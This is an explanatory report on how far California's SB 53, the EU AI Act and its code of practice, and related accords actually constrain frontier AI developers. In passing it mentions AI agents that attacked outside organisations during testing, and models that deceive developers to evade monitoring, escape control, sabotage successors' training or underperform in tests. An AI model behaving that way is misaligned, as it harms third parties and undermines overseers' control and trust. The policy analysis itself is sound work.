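# How Much Enacted AI Laws Constrain Frontier Developers

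## What makes an AI law a binding constraint?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The abilities that make these models useful could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and several American states enacted laws aimed at these developers. People disagree about how much the laws constrain the developers, partly because lawyers and economists use the word "binding" to mean different things.

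### Which models and which companies

Legislators who want to regulate only frontier developers need a measurable threshold, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A developer would have to run ten thousand of those chips continuously for about a year to reach California's threshold.

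Compute is a useful legal threshold because researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Direct tests of a model's abilities measure more closely what worries legislators, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, but advise against using it to decide which safeguards a developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns that a model's capabilities are an imperfect proxy for its risk, and that compute is an even less direct one.

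A fixed compute threshold also covers different models as the industry changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, while bigger budgets push more models over it. No known model had crossed 10^26 operations when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) appeared in February 2025. By October of that year, outside analysts put the number at a few, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, since later fine-tuning usually added around 1% to it. California's legislators chose to also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, which looks like the sounder choice now that developers use much more of their compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

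Alongside compute, which describes the model, SB 53 uses revenue as a rough guide to whether the company can afford to comply. An analysis for the California Assembly explains that lawmakers added a revenue test of $100 million a year to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and a later Assembly analysis records that they raised it to $500 million. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a startup with billions from investors but few sales could train an enormous model and escape most of the law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly acknowledges this gap in a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation.

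A company safety framework is a document in which a developer explains in advance how it will handle severe risks. Usually, the developer names dangerous capabilities, such as real help to someone making a nerve agent, and tests its new models for them. If a model has them, the developer adds safeguards before it releases the model or uses it widely in-house. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. These documents came before the American laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write and publish them, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

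### The counterfactual test

A duty is legally binding when a court or regulator can enforce it. In economics, a binding constraint is a limit that changes what someone does. A 130 km/h speed limit is legally binding on a tractor driver, but it doesn't change how they drive because the tractor can't go that fast. A duty in an AI law is therefore a binding constraint only if the developer would have acted differently without it, and is otherwise slack.

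Suppose a developer plans four weeks of safety testing before it releases a model. A law that requires six weeks binds because it adds two weeks of testing, while a law that requires two weeks is slack because it changes nothing. But if a rival is about to release a similar model and the developer cuts its plan to one week, the two-week law binds too.

| Developer's plan without a law | Under a two-week rule | Under a six-week rule |
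|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Tests for four weeks; the rule is slack | Tests for six weeks; the rule adds two |
| One week | Tests for two weeks; the rule adds one | Tests for six weeks; the rule adds five |

In general, a developer that plans *p* weeks and must do *r* weeks will do whichever is larger, so the law adds *r − p* weeks, or nothing if *p* is larger. Whether a duty is slack therefore depends on the developer and can change over time.

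This assumes that the developer obeys. Suppose each week of delay costs it $5 million, the fine for a breach is $1 million, and the regulator catches half of all breaches. Obeying the six-week rule costs $10 million, while breaking it costs $500,000 on average. A developer that considered only money would break the rule, so the duty would not constrain it despite having full legal force. Real companies also care about customers, staff and reputation, so this calculation overstates their incentive to break the rule, but it shows why the test should include fines and detection.

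In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but cautioned against reading much into this, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Full compliance with an AI law could likewise mean that the law requires little more than developers would have done anyway.

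There is direct evidence that parts of SB 53 were not binding constraints on some developers when it passed. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the transparency about risk testing the bill requires is something his company "actually already does". But the Legislature also found that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so a duty that does not constrain Anthropic may well constrain a company that publishes less.

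Anthropic made the case for slack duties when it endorsed the bill, arguing that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. This is the bottom row of the table. Anthropic has an interest in holding its rivals to a practice it already follows, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. However, a slack duty only prevents cuts below the level it sets, so under the two-week rule a developer can still halve its four weeks of testing. If a law only requires a developer to keep to its published testing period, the developer can publish a shorter one, and the main deterrent is having to do so publicly.

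The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a developer would have planned without the law. The evidence is always indirect, such as what the company did before, what companies not covered by the law do now, and what executives say. Even past behaviour can mislead, since a developer that expects a law may adopt the required practice early, and the law then seems not to constrain the developer when it takes effect.

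### Four kinds of instrument

Governments and companies have used four kinds of instrument on frontier AI, which differ in what they require developers to do. A rule of conduct requires or forbids an act, such as requiring six weeks of testing or forbidding the release of a model that fails. A disclosure duty lets the developer decide how to act but requires it to tell the public or the state what it has done. Two California bills on companion chatbots from 2025 show the difference. AB 1064 would have allowed a ban on offering such chatbots to minors unless they had been proved safe. SB 243, which the legislature passed, mainly requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to Georgetown's Massive Data Institute. Statutes mix these kinds of instrument, and SB 243 also forbids sexually explicit exchanges with users whom the operator knows to be minors.

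A code of practice is a detailed guide to meeting a duty set elsewhere in law. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the underlying duty binds them either way. The EU's code for general-purpose AI works like this. A voluntary accord has no such duty behind it. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump. Its signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency. The accord may still have legal consequences, since the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative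 Solution* counts this possibility among the accord's merits.

A document with no legal force can still change behaviour, as when a company that had no outside auditor hires one because of the accord. The clearest recent case of a constraint on a frontier developer came from a law that is not specific to frontier AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction lasted only weeks, but it easily passed the counterfactual test during that time.

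### Six points at which a law can lose force

A law must meet all six of the following conditions to constrain anyone.

1. Whom it covers. A six-week testing rule does nothing to a developer that sits under the compute or revenue line. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under SB 53 at a handful, which is by design.

2. What it demands. This is the height of the floor. A duty to publish a framework demands less than a duty to meet a standard that somebody other than the developer has written.

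3. What triggers it. A duty that starts when a company releases a model does nothing about harm during testing. That matters because AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 while their developers were still testing them, before any public release, as MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not reach OpenAI's case.

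4. When it applies. Legislators can pass a strict rule and date it years ahead, and developers then train several generations of models before it takes effect.

5. Whether anyone detects a breach. SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments and includes no systematic way to verify that they keep them, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). On this account enforcement rests on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

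6. What a breach costs. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and every company that counts as a large developer under it has revenue of more than $500 million a year. For the smallest of them the maximum fine is about a fifth of one percent of annual revenue.

### The laws, and what people claim for them

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. According to the lawyer Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a related Illinois law requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks,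 secure the models and report serious incidents. In *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting.

The strongest version of the critics' claim is that these laws write into law what the leading developers were already doing and leave the important decisions to them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) writes for the advocacy group Public Citizen that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate a model, what threshold justifies releasing it and what outsiders learn about it, and that such practices cannot replace enforceable public standards. Even Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed SB 53, said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

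Defenders of transparency laws such as SB 53 start from the premise that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would make frontier AI safer, and that the companies hold most of the relevant evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting risks serious harm. Defenders argue that a law requiring companies to disclose evidence eases this dilemma. The approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which gave it the motto "trust but verify". The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, SB 53 is a first layer for legislators to build on. California has at least proposed the next layer. Varona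 (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for legislation with safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

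## What does California's SB 53 require?

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Nearly all of its duties concern catastrophic risk, so their scope depends on how the law defines that term.

### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count toward the first threshold, though journalists sometimes report it as 50 or more deaths, as in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological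 or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm done together with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

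The single-incident condition excludes large losses that build up across separate incidents. If a model acting on its own defrauded ten thousand people of $200,000 each in unconnected scams, the victims would lose $2 billion in total, but each scam would fall far below the threshold. Unless a court treated the scams as one incident, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to assess that risk or plan for it.

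### Who owes what

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the compute threshold, so some duties apply long before release. The more demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also exceed the revenue threshold.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it at least yearly |
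| Transparency report for a new model | Basic facts such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk from in-house use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same duty |
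| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; tell staff their rights | Also run an anonymous internal reporting channel |

The civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that ignores the duties in the middle column cannot be fined under it.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. The core ones are setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, applying safeguards when a model reaches one, and reviewing those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside assessors and of national and international standards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to critical safety incidents, and the internal governance that makes staff follow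 the rules. It must also explain when the company will revise the framework and how it manages the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains basic product information, such as the languages and kinds of output the model supports and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also include what it found when it assessed the model under its framework. Either can put this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, so the requirement adds little work for those companies.

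SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to someone outside the company for use. Lending it to outside testers doesn't count, so a company that keeps its most capable model in-house never has to publish a report for it. This matters because some of the worst risks arise inside the companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the risk that AI systems a developer relies on heavily could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence staff use to judge whether they are safe.

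The summaries of in-house risk partly fill this gap. Large developers must send them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so what the office learns depends on how often and how thoroughly a developer assesses its in-house models, which the developer sets in its own framework. The office must limit the summaries to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

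A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

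Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require harm to have happened already. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft under this provision until somebody got hurt. The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, under which property damage from stolen weights is enough. Only the fourth kind, deception by a model, can give early warning, and the developer judges whether the deception showed a materially increased risk. After AI agents attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the list to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

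The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The concern can be that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence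 that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give anonymous complainants monthly updates and share the complaints with their officers and directors quarterly.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Employees outside the safety teams are still covered by California's general whistleblower statute, which protects people who report violations of law. They have much less protection if they report something dangerous but lawful, and a lot of dangerous conduct can be lawful when developers write their own standards.

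### A standard that each developer writes for itself

A large developer must publish its framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own published rules therefore breaks the law, which was not true of the promises companies made in Seoul. But the Legislature left the content of those rules to the developer, which sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and chooses the safeguards that go with them. Outside testing also seems to be optional, because a framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but nothing in the act obliges the company to hire any.

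Suppose developer A promises in its framework not to release a model that could help someone make a nerve agent until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards. Developer B promises in its framework that its senior staff will review the safeguards and use their judgement. Both frameworks cover the subject, so both are lawful. Each company then releases such a model after only an internal review. Only A has broken the law, although both did the same thing.

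The act therefore gives companies a legal reason to promise less, and the main deterrent is still publicity. It requires a framework to cover certain subjects, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for the company's models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes copying SB 53 into federal law, suggests that formal standards could set minimum safety measures based on the commitments companies already make.

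In SB 53, the California Legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but no section of the act requires such care. The California Assembly's analysts called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

### How a developer can change its framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material". The developer can weaken any commitment without anyone's consent and before telling the public.

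A company that is about to miss a commitment can therefore avoid a breach by rewriting the commitment first. It could adopt a weaker framework on 1 June, release a model under it on 2 June, and publish the new text and its reasons at the end of the month. A careful reader might notice the change sooner, because the model's transparency report has to summarise what the company did to fulfil its framework. But the reader couldn't do much about it, since the company would have complied with the law throughout.

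Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example of a safety promise that a developer withdrew without breaking it. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed this language, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

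Anthropic now promises to delay in much narrower circumstances. It promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such a model can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

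Anthropic (2026) gave a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that it might be unable to meet the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited a report by the think tank RAND that described the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

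The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, since Williams and Freund found that earlier versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They already doubted that the company would ever pause. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and came to think it better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. Their main remaining worry is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

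SB 53 was in force when Anthropic made the change, but by the company's account the act didn't apply to the change. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under the act, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The statute defines a framework loosely, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so someone could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is one as well. Even then, the act would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pledge, because the company published the new policy and its reasons on the day it took effect, within the 30 days allowed.

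Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly". That is a fair description, but the law still lets a developer abandon a safety commitment openly at any time.

Having two documents also limits the duty to comply. A developer can put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and only what it is sure to do in the document that the attorney general can enforce. Anthropic hasn't said this was its motive, and any company with good legal advice would probably consider this approach.

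A less noticed change in version 3.0 shows how much depends on the developer's own judgement. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic still did some of the work, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for such models.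 But no outsider had the power to check where the threshold was or to object when the company moved it.

The same freedom lets a developer tighten its rules. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists five versions between February and July 2026. In the April 29 version, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. If the state had to approve each revision, improvements like this would take longer too.

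### "Trust but verify"

The people who designed SB 53 chose to let developers decide their own methods. When Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked for rules informed by evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developed. His request led to the working group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener presented the amended SB 53 as built on the group's "trust, but verify" approach.

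SB 53 is meant to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, gives the fullest account of this reasoning. In its account, the law relies on companies, because of their technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

There is good evidence that legislators couldn't have written the tests into the statute. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk of a model helping someone make a weapon is low. The results don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. A statute that fixed a pass mark in 2025 would have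 been out of date within a year or so.

This argument justifies flexible methods, but not leaving the developer to judge its own results, because the company with the most expertise also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. Verification therefore matters a good deal, but SB 53 relies much more on trust. The state receives incident reports, summaries that the developers write themselves and whatever whistleblowers choose to tell it. The act forbids materially false statements and requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years, but it gives no agency the power to inspect a model, commission a test or reject a framework as inadequate.

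The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports now, but it will see incident reports and whistleblower complaints only in anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, Singer, Bateman and colleagues listed basic choices California had yet to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through information about incidents. They want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They are well informed but not entirely detached, because one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

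By then Newsom had accepted part of the criticism. Jefferson Public Radio reports that on 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require independent verification of developers' frameworks and external safety evaluators at AI companies. He also asked for advice on requiring a "kill switch" for emergencies, a provision of the bill he vetoed in 2024. That month he signed two bills that set standards for independent AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The registry should make credible auditors easier to find, but Newsom's order would have been unnecessary if SB 53 already required frontier developers to use one.

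Changing SB 53 takes another act of the Legislature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, legislators removed a provision letting the attorney general make rules under the act. Instead, the California Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer each year, starting by January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks this can work in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, but warns that Congress can take years to update a law even when people generally agree that it needs to change.

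## What do the EU AI Act and its code of practice require?

The EU AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, states frontier developers' duties in a few broad sentences, and a voluntary code of practice explains in much more detail how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers through its AI Office. The office can organise a revision of the code without new legislation, whereas California's rules for frontier developers are in a statute that only the Legislature can change.

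### Two tiers of model

The act applies to "providers", the companies that develop AI models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations. This compute threshold is a thousandth of SB 53's, so the lower tier includes many companies that are not frontier developers.

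Their duties are in Article 53 of the act, and the European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text. Every provider must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data;
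- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is in the upper tier. Apart from the copyright policy, the duties only require documentation. A provider could meet all four with a model that helps people build weapons, as long as it documented the model accurately.

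The upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike SB 53, the act sets no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage and does not require the harm to happen in a single incident. Ten thousand unconnected scams, which would probably fall outside SB 53, could count as a systemic risk under the act.

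The act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Ten thousand A100 chips would need about a year to reach California's threshold but only a little over five weeks to pass this one. A provider can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, a power that California's officials lack. The EU doesn't use a revenue test, so a startup with few sales but a large enough model is in the upper tier alongside Google, although the code lets smaller firms report in less detail.

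The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies with such models at a handful. The independent experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find better criteria. The Commission now says the threshold is under review.

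Article 55 adds four duties for the upper tier, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out. Providers must:

- evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
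- ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 requires developers to disclose incidents, but it also regulates their conduct by requiring them to test models, mitigate risks and maintain security. A developer can comply with SB 53 by promising little and keeping its word, but Article 55 would still require it to mitigate the risk.

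The EU duties apply less clearly to models that a company keeps in-house. Providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing an upper-tier model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. However, the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines extends the duties to models that a company uses in-house, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97, in the act's preamble, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. A company that kept its best model purely for its own research could argue that the duties did not cover that model, though Recital 97 would count against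 that argument.

### A voluntary code for binding duties

Article 55 doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough or what makes cybersecurity adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to fill in those details. Thirteen independent experts drew up its three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright help providers meet Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

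A provider that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a formal European technical standard, replaces it. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The act doesn't extend that presumption to the code, so the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had breached Article 55. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

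A company that has signed the code can point to the security measures the code lists and show that it has them. A company that hasn't signed owes no more security, but it has to persuade the Commission that its measures are enough, even if they are identical to a signatory's.

Signing is also a fairly light commitment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, a signatory can withdraw at any time, and an updated code applies only to companies that sign it again. The AI Office said it would not necessarily treat companies as having broken their commitments if they hadn't carried them all out immediately after signing.

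The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others include IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and ServiceNow, and many of the others are too small for the safety chapter to matter much. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that there were 26 signatories at the start and that Google signed despite concerns about the effect of the EU's rules on innovation.

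xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had announced in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign at all, claiming that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list either.

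The Commission expects companies that don't sign the code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this difference gives companies a real reason to sign only if the AI Office enforces it visibly. Even then, Meta may prefer the extra paperwork to the code's detailed commitments.

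### The Safety and Security chapter

The chapter contains ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

**Framework.** A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, much like the company frameworks that SB 53 covers. It must describe when the company will test its models, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as capabilities grow, and who is responsible. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached. The company must send the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it.

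The framework has to be "state-of-the-art". The code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and it defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as working best. The standard therefore depends on the industry as a whole, and a developer that promised much less than its peers would struggle to meet it. But if the leading developers all weakened their practices, the standard would probably fall too.

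**Identifying risks.** The developer must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that ranges from major accidents to the concentration of power, and it decides which of these its model poses.

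**Testing.** The developer tests the model for each risk, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods. That figure is only an example, so a developer could defend a shorter period, but it's the closest either law comes to setting a minimum testing time.

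Developers have the most freedom in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one higher than the model has reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. The code doesn't set the level of any tier, or how likely a disaster can be before the risk is unacceptable.

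Suppose 40 out of 100 novices can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen with a model's help, compared with 10 without it. One developer's framework requires strong safeguards once 30 novices succeed, and another's requires them at 50. The first developer must add safeguards before releasing the model, while the second can release it immediately, even after allowing a safety margin of five. In California, both would comply with the law by following their own frameworks. Under the code, the second developer must also justify its choice of 50 to the AI Office, which has read the first developer's framework.

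A signatory may go on developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If they aren't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess the risks again. This rule governs conduct and can stop a release, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself.

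The rule still matters for Anthropic, which dropped its general pledge to pause in February 2026 but remains a signatory to the code. The chapter contains no express exception for a developer whose rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. The code doesn't forbid a developer from trying to write one into its acceptance criteria, but the developer would have to justify it to the AI Office.

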